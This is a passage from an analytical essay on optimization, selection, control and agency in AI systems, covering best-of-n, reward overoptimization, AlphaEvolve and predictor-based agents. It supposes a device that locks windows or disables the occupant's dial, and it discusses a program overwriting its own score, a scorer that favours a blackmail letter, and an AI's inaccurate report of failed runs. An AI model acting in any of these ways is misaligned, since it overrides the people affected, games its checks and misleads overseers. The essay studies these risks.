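Now suppose the device can compare heating schedules. It now uses the whole equation, including the heater's 2.5 degrees, to predict the temperature over the next three steps under each of the eight possible on-off schedules. It scores each schedule by adding up how far the room will be from 20 °C at the end of each step. Starting at 20 °C, the ordinary thermostat would keep the heater off for one step and on for the next two, for a total error of about 2.5 degrees. The best schedule is on, off, on, with a total error of about 2.1 degrees. Because this device selects a schedule by its predicted effects, it is an optimizer in the sense of Hubinger and colleagues.

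Whether the device is an agent in Kenton and colleagues' sense depends more on whether it corrects its equation than on whether it compares schedules. If we install the cooler and leave the equation alone, the device will compare all eight schedules and still run the cooler, just as the thermostat did. Suppose instead that it checks its predictions. It expected 21 °C after the first step and finds 16 °C. The error is 5 degrees, exactly what we would see if the switch removed 2.5 degrees instead of adding them. The device corrects the equation, compares the schedules again and leaves the cooler off, so the room settles at 5 °C instead of −20 °C.

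A thermostat could try to adapt without this machinery by reversing its rule whenever the room gets colder with the switch on, but it would then turn off a working heater on the coldest days. In the column for −10 °C outside, the room falls from 17.0 to 16.8 °C even with the heater running. To tell whether the switch runs a cooler or the weather is cooling the room, the thermostat needs some estimate of how the temperature would have changed with the switch off.

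The device that compares schedules is still not the kind of consequentialist agent that the argument about looped predictors depends on. When it is −10 °C outside, its best schedule is to leave the heater on, and the room gets no warmer than 15 °C, as before. Like a chess program, it chooses well among the moves it was given, which here are only turning the heater on or off.

Finally, suppose the device can propose and carry out any action it can describe and predict. Closing the shutters might cut the room's heat loss from 10% of the gap to 8%, and the heater could then hold 20 °C even with −10 °C outside. Adding a second heater would also work, as would locking the window if the device predicts that the occupant will open it, or disabling the dial if it predicts that the occupant will turn it down. These last two actions score well for the same reason that closing the shutters does. The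 device could choose them without being given a wish to control the occupant, because it needs only a score that depends on the temperature, a long enough forecast and a list of options that includes the occupant's behaviour.

Consequentialist agency begins here, as the device starts to find new means when the usual one fails. It now needs far better predictions, about shutters, locks and people as well as heat. The theorem of Richens and colleagues becomes relevant because a device that reliably achieved long sequences of goals by such means would have to encode accurate information about how those means work. But the transition is gradual. A device that can use the heater and the shutters is still close to the chess program, and no particular addition to the list turns it into an agent.

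## Sampling many answers and keeping the best

In best-of-n sampling, a program sends a language model the same prompt n times, scores each answer, and returns only the one with the highest score. The program compares many answers but gets no feedback from the world, unlike a thermostat, which responds to feedback but doesn't compare alternatives.

```
answers = n separate replies from predictor(prompt)
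return the answer with the highest score
```

Sampling many answers and keeping the best is almost pure selection. The model generates each answer from the prompt alone, without using the others, and nothing outside the computer changes until the program returns the highest-scoring one. The program might score the answers with a set of tests, a proof checker or a second model that estimates how much people would like them.

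### How far it moves the predictor

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes best-of-n as taking the largest of n random numbers. Each possible answer has a rank u between 0 and 1, the probability that a single draw from the model would score lower. The rank of one random answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. The best of n answers ranks below t only if all n do, which has probability tⁿ. The best answer's rank therefore has density n·uⁿ⁻¹.

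Best-of-n multiplies the probability of an answer with rank u by that same density. The best answer becomes n times as likely. With n = 16, an answer in the middle of the ranking becomes about 2,000 times less likely.

The usual measure of distance between two sets of probabilities is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Here it is the average logarithm of that factor, taken over the answers that best-of-n returns:

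KL = ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln u for the winner) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The last step holds because ln u averages −1/n for the winner. Natural logarithms give the result in nats, and dividing by ln 2 (about 0.693) converts it to bits.

| Answers sampled | Distance in nats | Distance in bits | Chance of outscoring one fresh answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 2.65 | 94% |
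| 100 | 3.62 | 5.2 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 8.5 | 99.9% |

Once n is large, each doubling adds only about one bit, so reaching 20 bits would take nearly three million answers. These bits also differ slightly from Yudkowsky's. Typically, about one answer in a thousand is at least as good as the best of 1,000, which he would count as 10 bits. The KL figure is lower because only the very best possible answer becomes 1,000 times as likely, and the winner is usually slightly worse than that answer.

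The formula assumes that no two draws tie, but repeated answers do tie. Beirami and colleagues prove that in general it gives only an upper limit. If a model can write just two answers, equally likely and one better than the other, sampling can move it at most one bit, while the formula's value grows without limit as more answers are drawn. For long answers, which a model rarely repeats word for word, the formula is close to exact.

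### With a perfect checker

Suppose a model solves a programming problem in 1% of its attempts, and a checker always recognizes a correct solution. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, so best-of-100 succeeds 63% of the time. Reaching 99% takes 459 attempts. The model itself is no better, and picking one of the 100 answers at random would succeed only 1% of the time.

The 1% has to be the success rate on the problem at hand. If it is an average over a hundred problems, and the model always solves one and never solves the others, then a hundred attempts at each will still solve only one, because selection can only pick from answers the predictor produces.

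### When the scorer is wrong

Most questions have no perfect checker, so developers often use a reward model, which is trained on pairs of answers to predict which one a person would prefer. Some answers score well only because the reward model overrates them. These are its "false treasures", and a larger sample is more likely to contain one.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect. Asking people would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) stood in for them. Its verdicts on 100,000 pairs of answers supplied the data for smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then chose the best of n by the proxy's score and checked how the large model rated the winner. As n grew, this true score rose and then fell. If d is the square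 root of the KL distance, the curve was

true gain = d × (α − β·d)

where α and β depend on the proxy. They had fitted the curve with n no higher than 1,000 before testing it up to 60,000.

In the formula, the gain peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at d = α/β, where the KL distance is four times as large. If the gain peaked at 16 samples, for example, it would be back to zero at about 4,200. With more samples than that, the program would get better results by returning its first answer.

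Ordinary random error would not produce this fall. If the proxy score were the true score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance, the true score would rise, on average, half as much as the proxy score, and it would never fall. So either the noise had a different distribution, or the proxies' errors were largest on the unusual answers that turn up in a large sample.

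Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used larger models to measure how much a scorer's training data helps. The model that stood in for human judgment had 70 billion parameters. The proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion and were trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 test prompts they drew 8,192 answers, then looked for the n at which the true score peaked. The height of the peak grew roughly as the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only 40%. The exact curve is less certain, because for the smallest proxy √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation and log M explained 99.0%. Growth in proportion to M explained only 57%.

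They also prove a ceiling on the true gain:

true gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread of true quality among answers, K is the KL distance in nats, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. K measures how strongly the program selects, and the other term limits what the scorer can have learned. Once K exceeds the other term, further sampling can't raise the ceiling. If pM is 1,000, that happens at 7.6 nats, or roughly 5,400 samples.

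Two papers propose partial remedies. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which selecting on an imperfect score must eventually make answers worse, and proposes a way to tune the strength of selection to stop before that point. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same rise and fall on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but finds that accuracy keeps improving as n grows when scores are treated pessimistically.

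### Selecting again and again

Best-of-n starts from scratch with every answer. A program can find much better answers if it keeps its best ones and asks for variations on them. Suppose a good solution needs three separate improvements, each of which appears in 1% of attempts. A single attempt contains all three about one time in a million. But if the score goes up with each improvement, the program can collect them one at a time in about 300 attempts.

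FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that Romera-Paredes and colleagues described in *Nature* in January 2024, used this method in mathematics. One of its problems was to find a large cap set, which is a set of points, no three of them on a line, in a grid with three values along each dimension. FunSearch searched for a short program that would build the set, rather than for the points directly, and found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions. The previous record was 496.

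Its successor, AlphaEvolve (2025), works on longer programs. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. A person supplies instructions, a starting program and code that scores programs.
2. The system draws earlier programs from a database and puts them into a prompt.
3. A language model proposes changes to the code.
4. The system compiles the new programs and scores them.
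5. The best correct programs go into the database, and the process returns to step 2.

If the database kept only the top scorers, it would soon fill with near-copies of one program. AlphaEvolve therefore preserves variety, for example by dividing the programs into separate "islands" or by keeping the best program of each length. An early result was a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best previous general method, which applies a 1969 algorithm twice, needs 49.

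A person still decides what counts as success. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of mathematicians who use AlphaEvolve, reports that experts spent months discovering the constraints and scoring rules that would guide the system to valid solutions. AlphaEvolve can't change the scoring function.

Like simulated annealing, repeated selection normally gets a yes to only the first of the four questions, because it doesn't act on the world between candidates. It does resemble control a little, since earlier scores influence what the model writes next.

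Newer systems rely less purely on selection. In *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a persistent agent manages each island and runs its own experiments on a program before submitting it for scoring. On two design tasks, this system wrote better programs than an otherwise identical one that could not experiment, and it matched the other system's final quality with far fewer evaluations at a similar cost. A feedback loop had therefore taken over part of the work of selection, replacing many blind trials with a few informative ones.

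### Many short attempts or one long one

With a fixed amount of computing, a developer can run many separate attempts (parallel sampling) or let one attempt continue and build on itself (sequential sampling). Studies disagree about which works better, largely because they hold different things equal between the two methods.

*Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) found that parallel sampling did better than sequential sampling on both competition mathematics and programming when each produced the same number of answers. The main cause seems to be that models tend to repeat a previous answer when they can see it. In one case, a model's fifth, seventh and eighth attempts contained the same program, although the model was repeatedly told that the program failed a test. Longer prompts did not cause the gap,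 because adding up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code left accuracy at 61–64%. But the comparison did not hold compute equal, since the models also spent much less time reasoning on their later attempts.

In *The Sequential Edge*, Sharma and Chopra (2025) gave both methods the same number of tokens and got the opposite result. Sequential sampling won in 43 of 45 comparisons, in one case by 76.7% to 30.0% on a set of 30 competition problems. But they limited each attempt to 4,096 tokens, which is short for problems this hard, and only the sequential method let an unfinished attempt continue in the next step.

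Some problems require one long attempt. In an example from Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025), there are two separate paths, each L steps long, and the task is to find which of two endpoints connects to a given starting point. Looking at L − 1 points is enough to find out. A method that looks at (L − 2)/2 points or fewer is right exactly half the time, so each short attempt adds no more to a vote than a random guess would.

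*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, reports a larger comparison. Six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 were tested on one long attempt and on ten shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | One long attempt | Ten shorter attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
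| HealthBench | Medical questions | 0.501 | 0.784 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | 0.417 | 0.606 |
| TerminalBench | Tasks on a command line | 0.657 | 0.720 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 0.673 | 0.701 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 0.625 | 0.653 |

Splitting the budget across ten attempts did better than making one attempt on every benchmark, but by much less on the three where the model uses tools over many steps. On those three, ten attempts overtook one only near the largest budgets in the study. These figures overstate the benefit of parallel sampling, because they count a success if any of the ten attempts succeeds, as though a perfect checker chose among them. Newer models gained less from splitting the budget. On FrontierMath, three of them did worse with ten attempts than with one, although that test had only twelve problems.

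Models may also have become better at using one long attempt. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, an essay for the research organization Forethought (2026), James Tillman argues that the first reasoning models stopped improving once they had reasoned for as long as they ever did in training, while more recent ones keep improving well beyond that, probably because they learned to condense their earlier work and continue from it. In one experiment Tillman describes, a model trained with up to 24,000 tokens of reasoning was still improving at 128,000. The evidence for commercial models is circumstantial, since companies don't publish how long their models reason in training. Time also limits long attempts, since one that takes months is of little use to someone who needs an answer this week.

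Parallel sampling corresponds only loosely to selection, and sequential sampling only loosely to control. Parallel attempts amount to selection when something scores them and keeps one. A majority vote is a weaker case, since it only counts which answer is most common. Sequential attempts resemble control in that they form one trajectory, with each step depending on the last. But in many of these experiments, the only message between attempts was a request to answer again or to look for mistakes, so the later attempts added computation but no outside information. Sequential sampling becomes control when the program returns something the model could not have worked out alone, such as the error from running its code.

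Selection and control can also be nested. A long attempt contains selection if the model writes down three approaches and picks one. Ten agents working with tools are ten controllers, and keeping the best result is selection among them. This is easy on a benchmark, where each agent can have its own copy of the files, but impossible in a real negotiation, which can't be copied and run ten times.

### What the score is about

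AlphaEvolve broke a record that had stood for half a century, so it is clearly a strong optimizer. It still lacks consequentialist agency, because it scores programs rather than the effects of its own actions. In the matrix problem, a program scores higher if it uses fewer multiplications. A proposal to buy more computers, or to persuade Google not to switch AlphaEvolve off, would get no score. Drawing more samples doesn't change this, because it only finds programs that do better on the same measure.

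Such a system can still cause trouble. If a candidate program runs on the same machine as the scoring code and happens to overwrite its own score, selection will keep it, even though nothing in the system predicted this. Engineers therefore have good reason to isolate the scoring code from the programs it scores. But overwriting a score by accident is different from working out that control over the scorer would be useful and then looking for a way to get it.

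The argument gets harder if the scorer predicts real-world results. Suppose a tenant wants a landlord to repair the heating and asks a model to draft a letter. One scorer might rate the drafts for clarity and tone, and another might predict how likely each draft is to get the heating repaired. If the model writes a blackmail letter once in 500 drafts, at least one will appear in 3% of runs of 16 drafts and in 86% of runs of 1,000. The scorer for clarity and tone would probably mark that letter down, but the one that predicts repairs might well rank it first.

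Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, call an objective consequentialist if it scores outcomes regardless of how they came about. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent that pursues a fixed consequentialist objective will tend to cause a catastrophe, while random or simple behaviour is safe. With the right limit on its capabilities, the same agent produces valuable results, much as best-of-n does when it stops near the peak. The second letter scorer is consequentialist in their sense. But the agent in their theorem knows its environment and picks the best of all possible policies, whereas the letter program picks the best of a thousand drafts. The program also stops once it has returned a letter, so if the landlord ignores the letter, the program gets no feedback and doesn't try something else. The answer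 for this program is therefore yes to the first two questions and no to the other two.

Running such a scorer repeatedly also adds feedback. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a simulated robot arm. At each decision, a fixed model proposes up to 75 short sequences of movements. A physics simulator predicts the next five steps of each, and a formula scores them for progress and safety. The robot carries out the highest-scoring sequence, observes the result and chooses again.

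Across 60 tasks with a perfect predictor, increasing the number of candidates from 1 to 75 raised the share of tasks completed safely from 43.8% to 49.8% and cut the share with a safety violation from 10.3% to 4.5%. When Khattar and colleagues added errors to the predictor, safe completion reached only 47.0% and violations fell only to 9.1%. In some groups of tasks, more candidates made results worse. In the hardest tasks near people, with a predictor that exaggerated the arm's movements, safe completion fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75. Khattar and colleagues singled out this group because it showed the effect strongly, but the effect is the same over-optimization that Gao and colleagues found with text.

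This robot compares candidates, scores them by their predicted physical effects and uses feedback to choose its next action. It passes three of the four questions, as many as the thermostat that compared heating schedules and corrected its equation. It fails the fourth for much the same reason as the thermostat. Every candidate comes from the same fixed model, and the predictor looks only five steps ahead. If all 75 sequences reach for a pan from a blocked side, the program will choose the least bad one, and five steps later it will draw 75 more from the same model.

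## A tool-using agent that takes one action at a time

The robot arm's program compared up to 75 options before each movement, but most agents in everyday use carry out the first action the model proposes. The design goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which gave a language model one or two worked examples where a written thought came before each action and a result came after it. The model continued the pattern by writing a thought and then an action, such as a Wikipedia search, and a program ran the search and added the result to the text. On two simulated tasks, household chores in a text game and shopping on a mock website, this method beat systems trained specifically for them by 34 and 10 percentage points respectively.

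A thought in this scheme affects only what the model writes next. Coding agents such as Codex still run on the same loop, but they no longer need the worked examples because developers now train the models to reason in writing and to call tools.

### Fixing a bug in seven passes

Suppose a hotel's booking software sometimes charges guests for too few nights, and someone asks an agent to fix it. A run might go like this:

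| Pass | Thought | Action | Result added to the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find out what fails | Run the 40 tests | One fails: a stay from 28 to 30 March 2026 counts as one night instead of two |
| 2 | Look at the code that counts nights | Open the file | The code divides the seconds between the two midnights by 86,400 and rounds down |
| 3 | The count is one short, so add one | Edit the file | Saved |
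| 4 | Check the edit | Run the tests | The March test passes, but 25 others now fail |
| 5 | Clocks go forward on 29 March, so this stay lasts 47 hours, not 48; count calendar dates instead | Replace the calculation | Saved |
| 6 | Check again | Run the tests | All 40 pass |
| 7 | The task is done | None, only a closing message | The run ends |

The scaffold made the first edit because it had no other to choose from, and the 25 failures then changed what the model wrote next. The loop as written is control, because for the scaffold alone, as for the thermostat, only the question about feedback is answered yes.

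How close this program is to selection depends partly on whether its actions can be undone. The wrong edit in pass 3 did go into the file, but pass 5 replaced it, and no guest received a bill in the meantime. Demski's preferred criterion was whether only the final result matters or every step does. By that criterion, the run looks rather like a search through possible edits, one at a time, guided by the test results. If the same scaffold also sends the hotel's invoices, the resemblance disappears, because nobody can unsend a wrong invoice.

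### Retrying a step or restarting the task

Suppose a task has ten steps and each succeeds 90% of the time. An agent that never checks its work completes the task with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. If it notices each failure and retries once, a step fails only when both tries fail, which happens 1% of the time. The chance of completing the task is then 0.99¹⁰, or 90%. With retries, the task takes about 11 steps on average.

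Selection can get nearly as far by brute force. Five complete attempts all fail with probability 0.65⁵, so at least one works 88% of the time, at a cost of 50 steps. (Someone who checks each attempt as it finishes, and stops at the first success, needs about 25 steps on average.) The gap widens as tasks get longer:

| Method | Success, 10 steps | Steps taken | Success, 100 steps | Steps taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
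| One attempt, no checking | 35% | 10 | 0.003% | 100 |
| Retry each failed step once | 90% | 11 | 37% | 110 |
| Retry each failed step up to twice | 99% | 11 | 90% | 111 |
| Five complete attempts, keep the best | 88% | 50 | 0.01% | 500 |

A retry deals with a failure at the step where it happens, whereas a complete attempt has to go right from beginning to end. Complete attempts also need a world that can be reset, so that each starts from the same place. Retrying a step doesn't require a full reset, but it won't work if the failure ruins the steps around it, as when an agent deletes the only copy of a file.

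These figures assume that the agent notices every failure. If it notices only 80% of them, its chance of completing the ten-step task drops from 90% to 75%, and if it notices half, to 57%. Current models miss some failures. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on the everyday work of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. In a pilot experiment, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those blanks as a key finding about what the models could do. Retries would not have helped, because nothing in the run marked the blanks as failures.

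The figures also assume that a second try is as likely to work as the first. If the second try works only half the time, the chance of success on ten steps is 60%, and if whatever stopped the first try also stops the second, the chance is back to 35%. Yao and colleagues saw this in 2022, when their model sometimes repeated its earlier thoughts and actions and couldn't get out of the cycle. An agent in that position has to try something else.

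### A broad rule in place of a switch

The scaffold and the thermostat get the same four answers, but only the scaffold can be used to work on booking software. They differ in the rule that turns an observation into an action. The thermostat's rule has one threshold and two outputs, while the agent's rule is a language model, which accepts any text and can write any command. When the 25 tests failed, the agent used a fact about clock changes in its next thought, though no engineer had built that fact in for this job.

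The agent can also respond when its actions stop having their usual effects. Suppose the command that saves a file stops working without giving an error. The test results would be the same before and after an edit, and a good model might well open the file to check whether the edit was there. The thermostat, by contrast, ran the cooler forever because it could not detect a fault from any temperature reading.

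So both systems use feedback, and the agent adds the breadth of its predictor. This leaves open how the model arrives at its one proposal. It might have compared several fixes internally and kept the best, or it might have produced the kind of fix that usually follows such an error.

### Learned search and learned control

Demski names these two possibilities in *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*. A mesa-searcher is a trained network that runs its own search, such as a planning algorithm, in pursuit of an objective. ("Mesa" marks an optimizer that training has produced, as opposed to the training process.) A mesa-controller is a trained network that steers effectively towards an objective by any means, including thermostat-like rules and memorized responses. Plainer names for these are learned search and learned control. Learned search is what Hubinger and colleagues defined as optimization,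 and on Demski's definition it is one way of achieving learned control.

Demski sees no natural place to draw a line between searchers and controllers. The range starts with brute-force search through a large set of strategies. Searches that take shortcuts come next, then methods such as binary search, which exploit the structure of a problem but still go step by step. Calculus finds the answer without repeated steps, though it still involves real computation. Decision trees involve less, and a lookup table involves none. Demski proposes worrying about the whole range, since a searcher and a controller that are equally effective have the same consequences.

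The researcher Richard Ngo objected that this makes learned control another name for competence. Demski responded by excluding systems that are "totally myopic", such as one that answers each question well but doesn't push the world in any direction over many answers. He was unsure how to define myopia, and it is even harder to define for a predictor in a loop. The model stores nothing between calls, so each call is myopic in one sense, but the text can carry a plan from one call to the next.

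People usually worry less about learned control, because it is hard to see why a network would memorize effective strategies for a goal nobody trained it on. Demski answers that real networks compress strategies instead of storing them as a list, and that one efficient way to do this is to keep knowledge of the goal separate from knowledge of the world and combine the two when acting. This can happen without search, as it does in calculus. He thinks an explicitly represented goal might be the feature that matters most, because a system without one has little reason to keep going wrong in the same direction.

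The design of a language-model agent seems to provide something like this separation. The prompt states the goal, and the network's weights hold most of the knowledge. Anyone can replace "fix the booking software" with another sentence, and the agent can use the same knowledge for the new goal. The agent is therefore easy to redirect whether or not the model searches, and this is much of what the argument about looped predictors requires.

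A rival view holds that it is a mistake to look for a distinct search procedure inside these models. *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, an essay from a research training programme, compares a trained network to a chess grandmaster who has one second to move. The grandmaster has no time to work through possible continuations and relies on instinct, but years of working through them shaped that instinct. The move results from optimization and approximates it, but the grandmaster does no optimizing in that second. On this view, a trained model is a messy stack of such instincts with bits of search mixed in.

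The main argument for this is that good instincts would use the network's space better than a textbook search would. A language model passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. A textbook search repeats one simple operation many times, and since each layer has its own weights, the network would need a separate copy of that operation in every layer. The essay also cites DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, whose network plays Go better than the best humans even without its tree search, but notes that this doesn't show how the network does it.

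Unusually for this debate, the essay makes predictions. A network that learns the knapsack problem (packing the most valuable set of items into a limited space) shouldn't rediscover either of the standard step-by-step solutions. A language model should also use different internal machinery to suggest moves in chess and in Go, even though one search procedure could handle both. A commenter pointed to small transformers that, given a few examples of an unknown function, predict new values about as well as a network trained on those examples for 5,000 steps. The commenter took this as a sign that something like an iterative learning procedure runs inside them. One of the essay's authors found the evidence less conclusive than the commenter did, but agreed that a network that learned the standard knapsack method would change their view quite a bit.

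The argument about space applies to a single token. It is much weaker once the model writes its reasoning down, because each new token gets another pass through the layers with all the earlier text available. The essay acknowledges that writing step by step lets a model do fairly complicated reasoning. A loop extends this, since the text can grow for hours.

### Evidence of search inside the model

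The clearest early evidence came from Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program that normally combines a neural network with a tree search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) removed the search and studied what the network computes in one pass. They used a simple probe, a small model trained to extract information from a network's internal activity. In positions with a single best line of play, the probe could identify the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. When they altered the activity connected with that future move, the network became much worse at choosing the right current move. The network therefore looked ahead and used the result. But following one good line is only part of a search, which would also compare that line with others.

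In 2025, Anthropic found something similar when Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote verse. Researchers gave the model the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". Before the model wrote any of the next line, its activity already represented possible endings, including "rabbit" and "habit". Without intervention, it wrote a line ending in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed that word, the line ended in "habit", and when they inserted "green", the model wrote a sensible line ending in "green". This comes closer to a comparison of candidates, since two endings were represented at the same time. But the endings had to rhyme and make sense, not produce an effect on the world.

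Later work sets a stricter standard for evidence of planning. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes information about future output that a probe can detect from information that changes the output when researchers alter it. Only the second kind shows that the model uses a plan. A probe might find the word "rabbit" in a network that would have written the same line without it. According to that paper, earlier studies had established the weaker kind of evidence for some language models but had not settled where the plan is located or whether it moves during the computation. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) argues that this hidden planning increases as models get larger.

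Written reasoning is easier to inspect. Before pass 5, the model might have written that it could either round up or count calendar dates. A two-night stay when the clocks go back in October lasts 49 hours, so rounding up would charge for three nights, while counting dates gives two. The model would then be comparing two candidates by their predicted effects, entirely in text that the scaffold stores but never examines. A lecture slide from MIT OpenCourseWare lists such chains of thought as a search method alongside best-of-n, and puts feedback control under a different heading. As a general rule, that classification is too broad, because plenty of written reasoning follows a single idea from start to finish.

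The model also may not make its decision in the written reasoning. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) describes a conflict between studies. Some find that a model's internal state already contains a plan of its reasoning before it writes any, so the written steps might only repeat what the model has already settled on. Others suggest that the model is unlikely to have computed the whole path in advance. If the first group is right about the hotel example, the model had settled on calendar dates before it wrote the remark about October, and the remark did not affect the choice.

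We can't tell from this how often agents compare options when they could, and results on real work give only indirect evidence. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In the tests Hong and colleagues reported in October, models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones that call for judgment. They could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. Given many examples of Epoch's graphics and asked for a new one, Claude Fable 5.1 produced a chart too cluttered to communicate well, while an Epoch designer drew a simple one.

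This pattern would fit a model that mostly produces one good guess and a loop that mostly corrects it. The loop can correct bad code after a failed test, but a cluttered chart produces no error message. The model may still have searched internally, comparing several charts and judging them badly. A model that can't tell a cluttered chart from a clear one is a poor scorer, which limits what any selection can achieve, whether in the scaffold or in the model.

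Where a task does have a usable score, a scaffold outside the agent can make the comparison. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Papailiopoulos (2026) studied agents that tackle open-ended research problems by proposing a solution, testing it and using the result to plan the next. Separate runs of the same agent on the same task often levelled off at very different scores, and much more computing didn't close the gap. Each run had settled into one family of similar solutions, an "idea basin". The remedy was a scaffold that periodically split the agent into several copies, each of which kept the files but started with an empty conversation. After a fixed period, the scaffold continued from the copy with the highest score.

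Over 13 tasks, some with runs lasting several days, this raised the average score by 66.0% relative to a single run and by 44.4% relative to best-of-n, with equal compute. If the agents had already been comparing alternatives thoroughly, outside selection would have added less. The gain over best-of-n also fits the retry arithmetic, because choosing at intervals preserves the best copy's progress, while best-of-n can only pick among finished runs.

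### Two limits on agents made from predictors

Clearing the conversation may also help because a predictor treats the text so far as evidence, and in a loop it wrote much of that text itself. In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) derive two limits of using a predictor this way. They consider a model trained on records of agents at work. A program conditions the model on success and carries out whatever action it predicts. Both limits affect even a perfect predictor, so a larger model or more data of the same kind won't remove them.

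One of them is auto-suggestive delusion, which Ortega and colleagues described in 2021. An expert trader who can always tell whether a share is about to rise or fall, and who buys or sells accordingly, will always make a profit. The records show the trades and the profits but not what the expert knew. A predictor trained on them learns, correctly, that buying and selling are equally common and that profit follows both. When it has to trade, it can only pick at random, so it loses half the time. Yet it forecasts a profit every time, because a purchase in its data always meant that the price was about to rise, which isn't true of its own random purchases.

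The same thing can happen in text. A model that doesn't know who wrote a paper might guess "Maxwell" when asked. Its next prediction then starts from a text that names Maxwell as the author, and people who write such a statement have usually checked it. So the model continues as though it were true. In the bug-fixing run, the thought that the count was simply one short had the same standing in the text as a test result. The 25 failures showed that it was wrong. Without a test to run, the model could easily have kept building on the mistake.

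The other limit is predictor-policy incoherence, in which the model is wrong about its own future actions. Douglas and colleagues illustrate it with a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, so playing them is the best strategy. A heart on the first turn wins half the time, whatever comes later, and every other sequence loses.

Suppose we now train a predictor on players who choose at random. After a first diamond, they win only if the next two choices are also diamonds, which happens a quarter of the time. After a first heart, they win half the time. Winners are therefore twice as likely to have started with a heart as with a diamond, and a predictor conditioned on winning starts with a heart two times in three. If it starts with a diamond, it always plays two more, because no other continuation wins, so it would win every time. But it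 makes its first choice as if a random player would make the rest.

An agent with this fault avoids plans that need several good moves in a row. Suppose the ten-step task also has a shortcut that works half the time. People who complete each step 90% of the time and never check their work finish all ten steps only 35% of the time, so a predictor that learned from them would favour the shortcut. That could be the wrong choice for an agent that retries failed steps and would finish all ten 90% of the time.

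Replacing the conditioned predictor with a program that picks the best forecast doesn't solve the problem. In the card game, such a program would get forecasts of 25% for a diamond and 50% for a heart, so it would play a heart every time and win half its games, while the conditioned predictor wins two thirds. To do better, it would need forecasts of all three choices together.

### Whether later training removes the limits

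Retraining the predictor on its own successful games removes the incoherence, as the card game shows. The predictor now learns from a player who always follows a diamond with two more, so a first diamond always leads to a win, while a first heart does so half the time. Each round of retraining therefore doubles the odds of starting with a diamond rather than a heart. The chance of a first diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5, and exceeds 99% after ten rounds.

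Douglas and colleagues prove that, with enough rounds, the policy approaches an optimal one for any task with a fixed number of steps and finitely many states and actions. The proof assumes that the original predictor gives every action a nonzero probability in every state.

To study delusion, they built a game in which the player opens a padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game and five varied. The predictor learned from experts who knew the full code and always opened the lock. It could learn the ten fixed settings but had to guess the other five, and it still predicted that the lock would open. They then trained it on its own games, marking the ones where the lock stayed shut as failures. Their measure of delusion, the distance between the predicted and true chances of seeing the lock open, fell from 1.39 to 0.18. The success rate barely changed,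 from 16.3% to 17.1%. Retraining corrected the predictor's confidence, but the predictor still had no way to learn the five settings that varied.

They tested incoherence with noughts and crosses, against an opponent that moved at random. A predictor trained on all 255,168 possible games and conditioned on winning scored 0.71 per game when it went first, counting a draw as half a win. After one round of training on its own games it scored 0.82, and after a second, 0.83. Measured incoherence fell from 4.5 to 4.0 after the first round, then rose to 4.6 after the second. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees coherence only in the limit, but it shows that a player can improve without becoming more coherent.

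These are tiny models playing simple games, and Douglas and colleagues leave full-scale language models to future work. Still, developers do much the same thing when they use reinforcement learning. Today's coding agents have had a lot of this training, so both limits are probably much weaker in them than in a pure predictor, at least on tasks like those in their training. GPT-6 Astra's report on the blank answers looks a bit like a delusion, because it treated a consequence of its own settings as a fact about the models. But a careless human researcher could make the same mistake, and we can't determine the cause from one case.

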